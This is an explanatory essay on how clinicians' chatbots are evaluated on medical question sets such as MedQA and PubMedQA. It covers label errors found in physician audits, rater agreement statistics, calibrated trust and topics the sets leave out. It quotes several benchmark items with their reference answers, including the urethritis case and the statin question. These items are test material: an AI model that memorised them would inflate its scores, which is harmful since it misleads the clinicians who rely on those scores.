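# How clinicians judge and trust chatbot answers to medical questions

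## Medical question sets and what it means to trust an answer

The chatbots that doctors consult are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write a likely reply to whatever a user types. Some are general-purpose models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, while others are specialized clinical tools, such as OpenEvidence, which answer clinicians from the medical literature. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes clinicians using language models through public websites and through the software that holds their patients' records.

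Before doctors rely on a chatbot, someone has to measure how often it is right. The usual tool is a question set, or benchmark, which is a fixed collection of questions with agreed answers or scoring rules. In the simplest case, a model's score is its accuracy, the percentage of questions on which it gives the reference answer (the one counted as correct). Warner and colleagues gathered 30 medical question sets and tested 61 models on them.

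### Exam questions and open questions

Many of the best-known questions come from exams that doctors take. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) assembled MedQA from real and mock licensing exams, with 12,723 questions in its English part. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph, such as a 27-year-old man with pain on urination, recent unprotected sex, and white cells in his urine but a negative culture, and offers four possible causes. The right answer in this case is *Chlamydia trachomatis*. Such questions mostly test the ability to apply textbook knowledge to a case. Two medical experts found enough evidence in 18 standard textbooks to answer 88 of 100 sampled American questions. The best program of 2020 answered 36.7% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

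MedQA now distinguishes the leading models much less well than it once did. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen current models, and the best scored 94.7%, against 87.0% for human experts. When they removed the answer options from MedQA and two other exam-style sets and had twelve of the models write their own answers, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Much of a multiple-choice score therefore reflects skill at recognizing the right option or eliminating wrong ones, a skill that a model can't use when a doctor types in a question without options.

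Open questions come closer to that use. The model writes a free reply and a rater, usually a physician, scores it with an overall mark or against a rubric, a prewritten list of criteria with points. HealthBench, a prominent example, has 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Physicians' time is expensive, so many researchers now use an automated judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal did so for the free answers above, and had a veterinarian check 50 of the verdicts.

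### Building PubMedQA

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a reader can tell what a piece of medical research found. About 760,000 articles in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, have a question for a title. Some 120,000 of these also have an abstract with headed parts, ending in a conclusion, so they in effect contain both a question and its answer. The team used the title as the question and the abstract without its conclusion as the context, which the model may read. The conclusion became the "long answer", which the model does not see in the main test. The reference answer is a label of yes, no or maybe that sums up the conclusion.

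Their example is *Do Preoperative Statins Reduce Atrial Fibrillation after Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting?* (Sakamoto, Watanabe and Satou, 2011), a study of 221 patients from one hospital. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that often follows coronary bypass surgery, and statins are cholesterol-lowering drugs that might help to prevent it. According to the context, atrial fibrillation occurred in 16% of the statin group and 33% of the others (p = 0.005). The conclusion is that statins seem to reduce it, and the label is yes. To answer without the conclusion, a model has to find the relevant comparison and tell whether it favors statins. Jin and colleagues examined 200 of their items and found that 96.5% required reasoning about quantities.

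People labeled only a small part of the whole:

| Part of PubMedQA | Items | Source of the label | Yes / no / maybe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled | 1,000 | Two M.D. candidates | 55.2% / 33.8% / 11.0% |
| Unlabeled | 61,200 | None | – |
| Machine-made | 211,300 | Wording of the title | 92.8% / 7.2% / 0% |

The two large parts are training material. A simple rule selected the unlabeled questions by dropping titles that begin with words such as "what" or "which", or that ask the reader to choose between several things. For the machine-made items, a program turned titles that state a finding into questions and labeled each one "no" if the title contained a negation such as "do not have", and "yes" otherwise. The test consists of 500 of the 1,000 labeled items.

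A PubMedQA score means little unless the reader knows which part of the dataset it comes from. *DocTalk* (2026) reports 93.1% for a small open model, well above the best results of much stronger systems. But always answering yes would have scored 92.8% on the items in that evaluation, which is exactly the share of yes labels in the machine-made part of the dataset. On the 500 hand-labeled test questions, always answering yes scores 55.2%.

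Jin and colleagues went through 2,173 titles and discarded about half because they could not be answered yes, no or maybe. Two annotators, both M.D. candidates, then labeled each remaining item. One saw the whole item, including the conclusion, so labeling it required little reasoning, while the other saw only the question and the context. If the two labels matched, that label became the reference answer. If they differed, the annotators discussed the item and dropped it if they could not agree.

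Jin and colleagues needed a rule for when to use the label "maybe", because no drug helps every patient and so, on a strict view, the answer to nearly every medical question is "maybe". They based the label on the study at hand. If patients on a drug did significantly better than the control group, the answer is "yes", and if they did not, it is "no". The answer is "maybe" if the paper describes some conditions under which the answer is yes and others under which it is no, or if the question covers several treatments or diseases and the answer is yes for only some of them.

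The label thus records what one paper found, which may differ from what medicine as a whole has concluded. The literature is divided on whether statins reduce atrial fibrillation after heart surgery. *Dose dependent effect of statins on postoperative atrial fibrillation after cardiac surgery*, a study of 1,936 patients in Minneapolis, found atrial fibrillation in 31% of those who took statins and 29% of those who did not. *Perioperative statin administration with decreased risk of postoperative atrial fibrillation* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2017) pooled 18 randomized trials and found the risk about 31% lower with statins, with the benefit only in bypass patients. A 2018 review, *The Role of Statins in the Management of Patients Undergoing Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting*, reports both a large pooled reduction from twelve trials and the STICS trial, in which rosuvastatin brought no reduction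 among 1,922 patients. A cardiologist who knew these studies might well answer that the effect depends on the drug and the operation, and that answer would be marked wrong.

### Human and model scores

The human scores come from the annotators' first answers. On the test questions, the annotator who read the conclusions matched the final label 90.4% of the time, and the one who worked from the context alone matched it 78.0% of the time. Papers that compare models with doctors now use 78.0% as the "human expert" score. That is weak evidence of expert performance, because it comes from one M.D. candidate working alone, scored against labels that the same person helped settle. Jin and colleagues treat it as a lower bound, since several annotators together usually do better than one.

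Their best model in 2019, a version of BioBERT (an early language model with extra training on biomedical articles), reached 68.1%. GPT-4 scored 81.2% in 2023, and scores have risen little since. The fourteen models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested in September 2026 scored between 74.8% and 81.6%. Because there are only 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the best of those scores runs from 78.0% to 84.8%, so even the top model is not clearly ahead of the single annotator. *PubMed Reasoner* (Zhang, Liu and Murai, 2026) presents a system that searches the literature and scores 78.32%, which the paper describes as slightly better than human experts, though the margin is less than two questions in 500.

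MedQA shows no such plateau. The best score there rose from 60.2% in 2022 to 94.7% in 2026. The PubMedQA labels probably explain part of the difference. Twelve models in the 2026 comparison missed the same 42 test questions, some of which depend on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". Jin and colleagues had estimated their labeling error to be as low as 1%. They multiplied the two annotators' error rates (9.6% and 22%) and halved the product, reasoning that a wrong label survives only when both make the same mistake. This assumes that the mistakes are independent, but two people with similar training may well misread the same ambiguous abstract.

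the 1% to hold.

### Reading and recall

PubMedQA measures different things depending on whether the model is given the abstract. With the abstract, the task is to interpret the facts it contains. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) classes this as a closed-domain task, in contrast to the open-domain MedQA, where the model has to supply the knowledge. Without the abstract, the model has only the title, so it must either recall the study or guess from what it has learned about the subject.

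The reading version of PubMedQA requires little stored knowledge. In *Tug of Watts* (2026), a very small model, Qwen3 0.6B, scored 70.2% on PubMedQA but 38.6% on MedQA. Nananukul and Kejriwal found a similar pattern when they compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six companies. The larger model scored 8.8 points higher on MedQA and 1.3 points higher on PubMedQA.

*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2024) created the recall version by removing the contexts from the 500 questions, and later papers call it PubMedQA*. Scores are much lower without the contexts. *Reward-RAG* (2024) lists GPT-4 at 39.6% unaided and 70.6% once a search step had fetched relevant documents. Huang, Chen and Cheng (2026), in *SEMA-RAG*, gave the bare questions to five newer models, which scored between 38.4% and 53.6%, all below the 55.2% that always answering yes would earn. Searching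 textbooks and a clinical reference work helped somewhat, but the best result was 59.2%. That is unsurprising, since textbooks rarely record what one hospital found in 221 patients.

A chatbot's score when it is given the abstract therefore supports one use, interpreting a paper the doctor already has. It is weak evidence of how well the chatbot performs in the more common situation, where a doctor types a question and the chatbot has to find or remember the evidence.

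### Measuring agreement between raters

Reference answers and ratings both depend on people, and people differ. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same label, but some of that agreement would occur even if both labeled at random. Kappa takes the chance part out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

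Jin and colleagues report no kappa for their annotators, but a range can be estimated from their figures. One annotator's label differed from the final label on 9.6% of test items and the other's on 22%. Matching labels became final at once, so each of these differences came from a disagreement between the annotators. They therefore disagreed on at least 22% of items (if the differences overlapped as much as possible) and at most 31.6% (if they never overlapped), which puts observed agreement between 68.4% and 78%. If both used yes, no and maybe in about the proportions of the final labels, chance agreement is 0.552² + 0.338² + 0.110², or about 43%, and kappa is between 0.44 and 0.61. Most of that range counts as moderate agreement by common rules of thumb. The estimate covers only the items kept after discussion, and it reflects differences in information as well as judgment, because only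 one annotator could read the conclusion.

When raters give scores on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for accuracy, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers and not from the raters:

ICC = variation between answers / (variation between answers + variation from raters and chance)

An ICC of 0.4 means that 40% of the variance in scores comes from differences between the answers. Averaging over raters cancels some of the noise, so if one physician's scores have an ICC of 0.4, the average of five such physicians' scores has an ICC of about 0.77. Published ICCs can refer to either a single rater's scores or an average.

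A low ICC or kappa needs careful interpretation. If every answer in a study is good, the answers vary little in quality, and the ICC drops even when raters give similar scores. Kappa also tends to drop when one label dominates. Two raters who each said yes at random 93% of the time would agree on 87% of items, which leaves little room to show agreement above chance.

### Stated trust, reliance and calibrated trust

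Trust in a chatbot can mean several things, and studies measure them in different ways. Stated trust is what a doctor reports, for instance by marking 4 out of 5 beside "I trust this answer". Reliance is acting on the answer, for instance by prescribing a statin it recommends or changing a diagnosis to match the chatbot's. Stated trust and reliance don't always match. One doctor may express doubts about chatbots and still paste a reply into a patient's notes, while another may rate an answer highly and look up the guideline anyway.

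Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how often the answers are right. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and two doctors each accept 90 of the answers. The first accepts 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones, which is 90% of each, so she is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. The second accepts 78 right answers and 12 wrong ones. His trust is better calibrated, though he still accepts most of the wrong answers. Because both doctors accept the same number of answers, researchers can tell them apart only if they know which answers were wrong.

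An accuracy score is of limited help to either doctor because it doesn't show which answers are wrong. A model that scores 81.6% on PubMedQA will get roughly one in five such questions wrong.

Automation bias is accepting a machine's wrong advice when one's own judgment would have been better. It is hard to measure because researchers need to know what the doctor would have done alone. A doctor who would have missed the diagnosis anyway does no worse by following a chatbot that also misses it. Researchers can ask doctors for an answer before showing them the advice, or compare them with similar doctors who never see it. If, say, 75% of doctors diagnose a case correctly unaided and 60% do so after a wrong suggestion, the bad advice lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points. The opposite error, rejecting correct advice, also harms patients, and a doctor who distrusts every answer makes it often.

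## Physicians' checks of the questions and their official answers

A score on a question set is only as reliable as the questions and their reference answers. Physicians have reviewed both and found faults, but the number depends heavily on who the reviewers were and what they counted as a fault.

### One physician's reading of four question sets

For the *Medmarks* suite, Warner and colleagues had a practicing physician read samples from PubMedQA, MedQA, MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exam questions) and CareQA (healthcare exam questions, in English). The physician judged whether each question was clear and gave enough information to answer, and whether the answer choices were correct and clinically appropriate.

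The MedMCQA examples are mostly badly worded. One reads "Blockers are indicated in" and gives the options phobia, schizophrenia, anxiety and mania. The reviewer assumed "blockers" meant beta-blockers. Another reads "Concentration of tropicamide" (an eye drop that widens the pupil) and lists four numbers without units, although a solution of the drug can have any concentration. A question about the right blade angle for cleaning the roots of teeth has only the letters A to D as its options.

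The MedQA examples lack material that an exam candidate would have had. In one, a 23-year-old woman is embarrassed about her nails, and the question depends on a photograph that the dataset does not contain. Another includes the instruction "refer to the summary above" but has no summary. A third describes a 63-year-old man with chest pain and relies on a missing ECG. The reviewer called that one unanswerable, which seems too strict. The man has an irregular pulse of 136 and a blood pressure of 85/55, and many doctors would suspect a dangerously fast rhythm and prepare to shock the heart without seeing the ECG. The text of the nail question has no comparable clues.

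In CareQA, the reviewer objected to the medical content of the official answers. One question describes a diabetic patient with a fever and a large, painful swelling beside the anus, with dying skin over it. The choices are surgical drainage, antibiotics and waiting, admission for tests, or drainage through a needle. The reviewer agreed with surgery but added that the patient should also receive antibiotics, and no option combines the two. Another question asks for a single antibiotic to start in a ventilated man with severe pneumonia who works at a pig farm. The reviewer called the treatment inappropriate, citing a 2019 American guideline that recommends combinations of drugs in severe cases. Following the answer key exactly might harm either patient.

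The first problem is less severe in a free-text version of the same exam. Warner and colleagues instruct the automated judge to assume that a CareQA reference answer is correct but often incomplete, so a model that adds the antibiotics doesn't necessarily lose marks. They also noticed that some newer models have enough medical knowledge to correct a poor reference answer while grading, which they consider both a benefit and a problem. When they do, the score partly reflects the judge model's own answer about the right treatment.

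The four PubMedQA examples look worst of all, but they almost certainly do not affect the scores that papers report:

- "Are reasons why erupted third molars extracted in a public university in Mexico?"
- "Do a critical analysis of secondary overtriage to a Level I trauma center?"
- "Do youth walking and biking rates vary by environments around 5 Louisiana schools?"
- The word "Does" followed by a title in square brackets, "Descriptive study of healthcare professionals' management of tick bite".

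The reviewer could not understand the question about molars, found no clinical relevance in the one about Louisiana, and said that the other two were not questions. All four fit the pattern of PubMedQA's machine-made items, which a program wrote by putting "is", "are", "do" or "does" in front of a title and adding a question mark. The program was supposed to choose only titles that state a finding, but it probably mistook nouns such as "study" for verbs. In the hand-labeled items, the article's authors wrote the question. The identifiers of the four examples lie within 17,000 of one another in an index of more than 25 million articles, so the reviewer may have read neighboring entries in one file.

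Warner and colleagues score models only on the 500 hand-labeled test questions, so these examples are weak evidence about the PubMedQA results in their suite. They matter more to anyone who trains a model on the machine-made items or reports a score on them. The complaint about relevance could still apply to the hand-labeled questions, because Jin and colleagues chose articles for having a question as a title, not for being useful to a doctor.

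Warner and colleagues write that many questions have these faults, but they do not report how many questions the physician read or how many failed, so the rate is unknown. Even with those numbers, a small sample would give only a rough estimate. A reviewer who found four bad questions among 50 could conclude only that the true share was probably between 2% and 19%. With one reader, it is also impossible to tell a fault from an opinion. A pediatrician who worries about childhood obesity, for example, might well think it relevant to ask how many children walk to school in Louisiana. The models in the suite averaged 65.6% on MedMCQA and 78.4% on MedQA, and the review cannot show how much of that gap comes from bad wording.

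### Relabeling the MedQA test

Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger check in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, a paper on Med-Gemini, the medical version of Google's Gemini models. They recruited 18 primary care physicians in the United States to go through all 1,273 questions in the MedQA test, with at least three physicians on each question. Med-Gemini is now old, but researchers still use MedQA.

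The physicians worked in two steps:

1. They saw the question and its four options and chose every option that they thought appropriate. They also noted whether the question referred to a missing figure, lab result or similar item, and whether having it would change their answer.
2. They then saw the official answer and could revise their choice.

Saab and colleagues hid the official answer from the physicians at first because seeing it would have biased their judgments about missing information. For example, a doctor who already knows that the answer is an electric shock can easily decide that the missing ECG wasn't needed. The researchers then revealed the answer because a doctor who picks another option may have forgotten a fact. They counted a label error only when a physician had seen the official answer and still did not select it. If a physician still chose more than one option, they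 counted the question as ambiguous.

To combine the ratings, the team repeatedly drew random panels of three ratings for each question. Under the strict rule, which required all three to agree, 3.8% of questions lacked information, 2.9% probably had a wrong official answer and 0.7% were ambiguous, for a total of 7.4%, or about 94 questions. When only a majority had to agree, the team discarded up to 20.9%.

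The official answer also strongly influenced the physicians. Before they saw it, the options chosen by different physicians overlapped by about 50% on average, and afterwards by about 75%. Some must have recognized a correct answer they had missed, but others may have deferred to the key, and the study's design cannot separate the two. If many deferred, the true share of wrong official answers is higher than 2.9%. On the other hand, some of the physicians' objections may have been mistakes, because they were generalists answering questions from many specialties, spent an average of about four minutes on each, and were not instructed to look anything up. Some also seem to have hedged by adding the official answer to their own choice instead of switching to it. On the questions left after the team removed those with missing information or label errors, physicians picked an average of 1.065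 options before seeing the official answer and 1.119 after.

Removing the faulty questions raised Med-Gemini's score only a little, from 91.1% to 91.8% under the strict rule and 92.9% under the majority rule. The model missed about 113 questions before the strict filter and about 97 after it. The filter therefore removed about 16 questions that the model had missed and nearly 80 for which it had given the official answer, so the model gave the official answer to roughly four in five of the questions that physicians considered unfit. It may have guessed well from the remaining text, as a doctor might with the missing ECG, or the questions may have been in its training data.

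The faulty questions matter more now that scores are higher. The best model in Nananukul and Kejriwal's 2026 comparison scored 94.7% on MedQA, missing about 67 questions, fewer than the 94 that the physicians flagged under the strict rule. Differences of a point or two between today's leading models could come entirely from how they answer questions with a missing picture or a wrong official answer.

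### How many PubMedQA labels are wrong

For PubMedQA's hand-labeled items, Jin and colleagues offered a calculation from the two annotators' error rates in place of an audit:

0.22 × 0.096 / 2 = 0.0106

This is about 1%, or five of the 500 test questions. The calculation divides by two because each question has three possible labels, two of them wrong. When both annotators are wrong, they pick the same wrong label by chance half the time, and the mistake survives.

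It would be reasonable to assume that the two annotators' mistakes are independent if they were slips of attention, but many probably come from the questions themselves. One hand-labeled item asks whether sternal fracture in growing children is "a rare and often overlooked fracture", based on a study of four children treated over two years. One reader could answer "yes", while another could accept that the fracture is rare but doubt that doctors often overlook it, and answer "maybe". Both annotators are more likely to make a mistake on a question like that than on a plain comparison of two drugs. They may also make the same mistake, because they read the same abstract. In three-quarters of the items that Jin and colleagues examined, the abstract includes a written interpretation of its numbers, so an abstract that overstates a weak result could mislead both annotators.

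The effect of this can be worked out roughly. Suppose that the published error rates are right but that all the mistakes fall on a limited group of difficult questions, and that within this group the two annotators' mistakes are independent. The smaller the group, the more often both annotators are wrong at once:

| Share of questions that attract all the mistakes | Wrong labels if mistakes split evenly between the two wrong answers | Wrong labels if both annotators always make the same mistake |
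|---|---|---|
| 100% (the original assumption) | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| 22% (the smallest group possible) | 4.8% | 9.6% |

So the same two error rates are compatible with anything from five to 48 wrong labels among the 500 test questions. The true number is probably in between, since some mistakes are surely slips. Jin and colleagues wrote only that the rate "could be as low as" 1%, which makes 1% a lower bound rather than a measurement.

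Matching labels became final automatically, so a mistake that both annotators made counted as correct for both. The two error rates therefore include only mistakes that led to a disagreement, but the formula uses them to estimate mistakes that didn't. The formula also assumes that every discussion ended with the right label. The annotators disagreed on at least 22% of the test questions, and if they settled one in ten of those wrongly, that alone would add about two percentage points to the share of wrong labels.

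Mistakes that the original labelers share can be found only if new people label the items. The 42 test questions that twelve models all missed in 2026 would be a sensible place to start. They make up 8.4% of the test, which is within the table's range. But models trained on similar text can also share mistakes, so their agreement against a label is a reason to check it, not proof that it is wrong.

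### The statin question

A label that both annotators got right can still look wrong to a specialist. The statin item is a good example because its label is correct under PubMedQA's rule and large trials have since tested the claim.

The "yes" rests on one study of 221 bypass patients, which found atrial fibrillation in 16% of those taking statins and 33% of the rest. The overall rate was 26%, which implies that about 41% of the patients, or roughly 90 people, were taking statins. With groups of that size, the 17-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 28 points, which excludes zero but ranges from a modest benefit to a very large one. The study also compared patients whose doctors had already prescribed statins with patients whose doctors had not, and such groups can differ in other ways that affect the heart.

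The STICS trial of rosuvastatin, published in 2016, avoided that problem by assigning treatment at random. It had almost nine times as many patients as the bypass study and found no reduction in atrial fibrillation. A cardiologist who knows the trial has good grounds for answering "no", and "maybe" is defensible too, since pooled results from smaller trials favor the drugs. PubMedQA counts both answers as mistakes, although the trial was published three years before the dataset.

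Whether this is a label error depends on how the auditor reads the question. Jin and colleagues wrote that their answers are "not universal but context-dependent", and on that reading "yes" is right. If the physicians in Saab and colleagues' procedure had judged the item from their own knowledge, some would have kept their "no" after seeing the official "yes" and so recorded an error. An audit of PubMedQA that did not first settle which reading to use would mix items where the annotators misread the abstract with items where later research has superseded the paper. Adding "in this study" to each question would remove most of the confusion.

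The wording causes few problems when a model is given the abstract, which shows which study the question is about. It does cause problems in the version of PubMedQA that removes the abstracts, where a model that learned about the 2016 trial in training and answers "no" is marked wrong, while one that never encountered the trial and guesses "yes" is marked right.

### Checks before a question set comes out

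Newer question sets often start from text written by language models, which makes checking more urgent. *ClinicalBench* (2026) has 400 questions about hospital records, with reference answers that a model wrote without any physician's review. An audit of 120 of these questions kept 45 unchanged, called for corrected answers to 55 and recommended replacing the other 20. The paper's results use a version with a total of 54 corrected answers. If the audited questions were typical, most of the wrong answers are still in that version. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) found similar problems in an older medical-calculation set. The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* states that medical professionals have not yet reviewed all of its questions.

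Even when physicians check every item, researchers must decide whose objections count. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes BRIE, a set of model-written questions about patients' charts. Fifteen physicians reviewed it, two for each entry, with the full chart available. They looked for clinical relevance, for answers with invented or missing information, and for "leakage", meaning details from the visit itself that a doctor preparing for it could not have known. The final 508 questions include every suitable one whose answer at least one of the two physicians found faultless, so an answer could stay in even if the other physician had found something missing. Saab and colleagues' strict rule also favored keeping questions, since a single dissenter on a panel could keep one in. Both rules kept more questions than removing an item after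 one objection would have.

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, had four medical students in their clinical years review the questions in MedicalAgentsBench. The set collects hard questions, meaning those that fewer than half of the tested models answered correctly, from eight existing sets, including MedQA, PubMedQA and MedMCQA. The students first discussed ten sample questions to agree on the criteria, then worked separately. The group considered any question that one of them flagged and removed it if at least two agreed with the concern. They removed 21 questions, five for wrong answers, five for too little clinical context and 11 for clinical irrelevance, leaving 862. Shao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.62 for the students' agreement on how many steps of reasoning a question needs, but none for their judgments about faults.

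Five wrong answers is a small number for a set of questions chosen because models miss them, since this method also selects questions with wrong labels. Suppose that 3.5% of PubMedQA's 500 test labels, or about 18, are wrong, as in the third row of the table above. If the models usually read those abstracts correctly, their answers conflict with the labels, and nearly all 18 questions count as hard. MedicalAgentsBench takes 100 questions from PubMedQA, so up to about a sixth of them could have a wrong label. Saab and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in MedQA. On the questions that Med-Gemini missed, the physicians' answers overlapped by only about 55% even after they had seen the official answer, compared with 78% on the questions it got right. The students may have overlooked some wrong labels, or PubMedQA's labels may be better than the table allows. The students' review cannot settle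 this, because they judged answers against current guidelines, which are seldom enough to tell whether someone has misread an abstract.

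## Which subjects the question sets leave out

A question set can have flawless answers and still cover the wrong subjects. If a doctor asks a chatbot which blood pressure drug to give a woman who is breastfeeding, and the question sets contain nothing similar, the chatbot's scores give no guide to its answer. The model may also have learned too little about the subject, or the chatbot may have failed to find trials that it needed to answer the question. Adding questions would address the gap in the test, while the other two problems call for a better-informed model and a better search. Subjects missing from the test are the hardest of these problems to notice because they produce no scores.

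### The skew in PubMedQA

Medical librarians tag PubMed articles with terms from a fixed list, the Medical Subject Headings. Jin and colleagues compared the tags on PubMedQA's articles with those on the 200,000 most recent PubMed articles. Headings that were significantly more common in PubMedQA included pregnancy outcome, socioeconomic factors, risk assessment, survival analysis, prospective studies, case-control studies and reference values.

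They tested the differences with a two-proportion z-test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of articles with a given heading in the two collections, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of articles in each collection, and p is the share in the two combined. If z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, the usual threshold for significance.

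With many articles, tiny differences pass this test. A heading that appears on 1% of recent PubMed articles would be significantly over-represented in PubMedQA at a share of about 1.09% if Jin and colleagues compared all 62,200 articles with questions for titles, or about 1.6% if they compared only the 1,000 hand-labeled ones. They report neither the size of the differences nor which articles they used, so the skew could be large or trivial. They also mention no correction for testing many headings. Without one, about 25 of every 1,000 headings with no real difference would look over-represented by chance.

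Most of the seven headings describe study methods, and only pregnancy outcome is clearly a clinical subject. PubMed also contains a great deal of laboratory biology, so doctors would probably welcome PubMedQA's excess of clinical research, which Jin and colleagues present as an advantage. They did not list under-represented topics or compare PubMedQA with the questions doctors ask.

PubMedQA takes its questions from article titles, and its selection rules leave out many subjects. Only about 3% of PubMed's articles have questions for titles, and only about 0.5% also have suitable abstracts. The answer must also be yes, no or maybe, which excludes almost any question that begins with "which", "how much" or "how long". This rule excluded a title about bladder cancer ending "What Is Missing for a Better Therapeutic Approach?" PubMedQA can include a question about whether ibuprofen increases blood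 loss during hip replacement, but not one about which painkiller to give instead, or at what dose.

The titles used as questions also come from researchers who had just done a study that could answer them. This leaves out questions that nobody has studied, and most that are already settled, since few researchers run a new study on a settled matter, though doctors ask both kinds. Of the 200 questions that Jin and colleagues classified, 36.5% ask whether a factor influences an outcome, 26.0% whether a therapy is good or necessary, 18.0% whether a statement is true, and 18.0% whether two things are related.

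Even a representative selection would miss some subjects, because the test has only 500 questions. A subject that makes up 0.2% of the source articles would be absent from more than a third of random sets of 500 questions.

### What clinicians type in

In October 2026, JAMA published the first large study of how clinicians use one of these tools, by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, it covers about 950,000 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners in the United States who used OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265, and the clinicians sent about 270 million queries in total. The researchers used a language model to sort the queries by purpose and topic. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of queries, most commonly decisions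 about treatment and management, and diagnosis accounted for 13.9%.

A French-language blog post on the study, *OpenEvidence* (2026), puts treatment at 33.1% of physicians' questions and says that most published evaluations test diagnosis or use exam questions. It concludes that the reliability of these tools in choosing treatments and doses is largely unknown. That is a little too strong, because some exam questions are about treatment, including the CareQA questions on the abscess and the pneumonia. About a quarter of the PubMedQA items that Jin and colleagues sampled are also about therapies. The question sets and physicians' queries overlap a good deal by topic, and the larger mismatch is in the kind of question. PubMedQA questions are about whether a treatment worked on average in one group of patients, but a doctor usually wants to know what to do for a particular patient, who may have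 failing kidneys and already take five other drugs.

The study is a limited guide to what question sets should contain. It covers only OpenEvidence, and clinicians may take other requests, such as drafting a letter, to a general-purpose model. The language model that sorted the queries may have misclassified some. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and JAMA's publisher licenses content to it, as the French post notes. These limits are not strong reasons to doubt the broad pattern, which can also be checked against the questions on MedArena, a website where clinicians compare chatbots' answers to their own questions.

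### Questions outside the clinician's own field

Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), an essay that summarizes the JAMA study, reports that the share of questions outside the clinician's own field ranged from 35% to 88% across specialties, with emergency medicine the highest. The emergency medicine figure probably exaggerates how unfamiliar the questions were, since emergency doctors treat every kind of illness and a question about a heart attack may count as cardiology. People also naturally look up what they don't know.

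Leaving out subjects matters because it takes knowledge to spot a wrong answer. A cardiologist who reads the wrong dose of a heart drug will probably notice. A dermatologist may not, and has to rely on other signs, such as how confident the answer sounds or how many references it has. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and a doctor catches 60% of the wrong answers in her own field but only 20% of those outside it. If all 20 are in her field, she accepts 8 of them. If 10 are outside it, she accepts 12, so her trust is less well calibrated even though the chatbot is just as accurate.

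The heaviest users may also be less able to catch mistakes. Nonalgorithmic reports that doctors within ten years of graduation used the tool about 2.5 times as much as expected from their share of the workforce, and doctors in training 1.8 times as much.

When clinicians ask questions outside their own field, the choice of raters affects what a study measures. If a specialist scores each answer, the study measures how good the answers are, but not whether the people who ask such questions would have noticed the mistakes. If the clinicians who asked the questions do the scoring, many of them will be judging answers in a field they know less well. Ideally a study would collect both scores for the same answers, and the difference between them would show how many errors the tool's users miss.

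### Women's health

In *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models*, Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) tested models on women's health, which they considered neglected, partly because medical research has long under-represented women. They recruited 17 experts: six physicians, five pharmacists, five researchers and a nurse practitioner. Over six weeks, the experts posed as patients, clinicians or people looking for evidence and wrote realistic questions about situations in which care may differ for women. One of 13 models, chosen at random, answered each question, and the expert judged the answer without knowing which model had written it. Experts who rejected an answer had to explain the error and, where possible, cite a source.

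The experts asked 345 questions, and the models answered 249 of them (72.2%) correctly. The other 96 became the question set, which all 13 models then answered, failing about 60% of the time. GPT-5 did best, failing 46.9% of the time.

The 60% figure is easy to misread because the set includes only questions that a model had already failed. A better estimate of how often these models fail on experts' questions about women's health is the 27.8% from the first round, before the questions were filtered this way. That estimate is also uncertain, because the experts submitted 143 failures and the team dropped 47 of them, including duplicates, questions that were not specific to women and errors that seemed too minor. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are more useful for finding weak subjects than for judging today's chatbots.

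The grading in the second round lowered the failure rate. A single evaluator with a doctorate in clinical sciences checked each answer only for the error that the expert had originally found, so an answer that avoided that error but made another one passed.

The differences between subjects are hard to interpret. The failure rate was 76.9% in neurology, 67.8% in oncology, 59.9% in emergency medicine, 57.5% in primary care and 56.7% in obstetrics and gynecology. But the neurology rate comes from three questions and the oncology rate from eleven. Asking 13 models the same three questions gives 39 answers, but they are weak evidence about neurology in general.

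In one of the failures, an expert described an emergency patient with severe breathlessness, frothy pink sputum and high blood pressure, and asked which ACE inhibitor to give and at what dose. ACE inhibitors are blood pressure drugs that can harm a fetus. The expert also mentioned that an ultrasound probe had picked up two heart tones, intending this as a sign of pregnancy. The model recommended 1.25 mg of intravenous enalaprilat and listed pregnancy among the reasons to avoid the drug, but it did not connect that warning with the patient.

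PubMedQA would be unlikely to catch a chatbot's failure to notice that a patient is pregnant, even though pregnancy outcome is one of its over-represented headings. Its questions about pregnancy come with a study to interpret and don't describe a patient whose pregnancy the reader has to notice.

### Rare specialties

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,756 cases in English and Chinese, collected from four online medical communities instead of written by experts. The cases cover 38 specialties and come only from discussions from 2023 or later with a reply from a verified physician. A program turned each physician's reply into a rubric, with about six criteria per case. GPT-5.2 did best of 38 models, with 39.2% of the available points.

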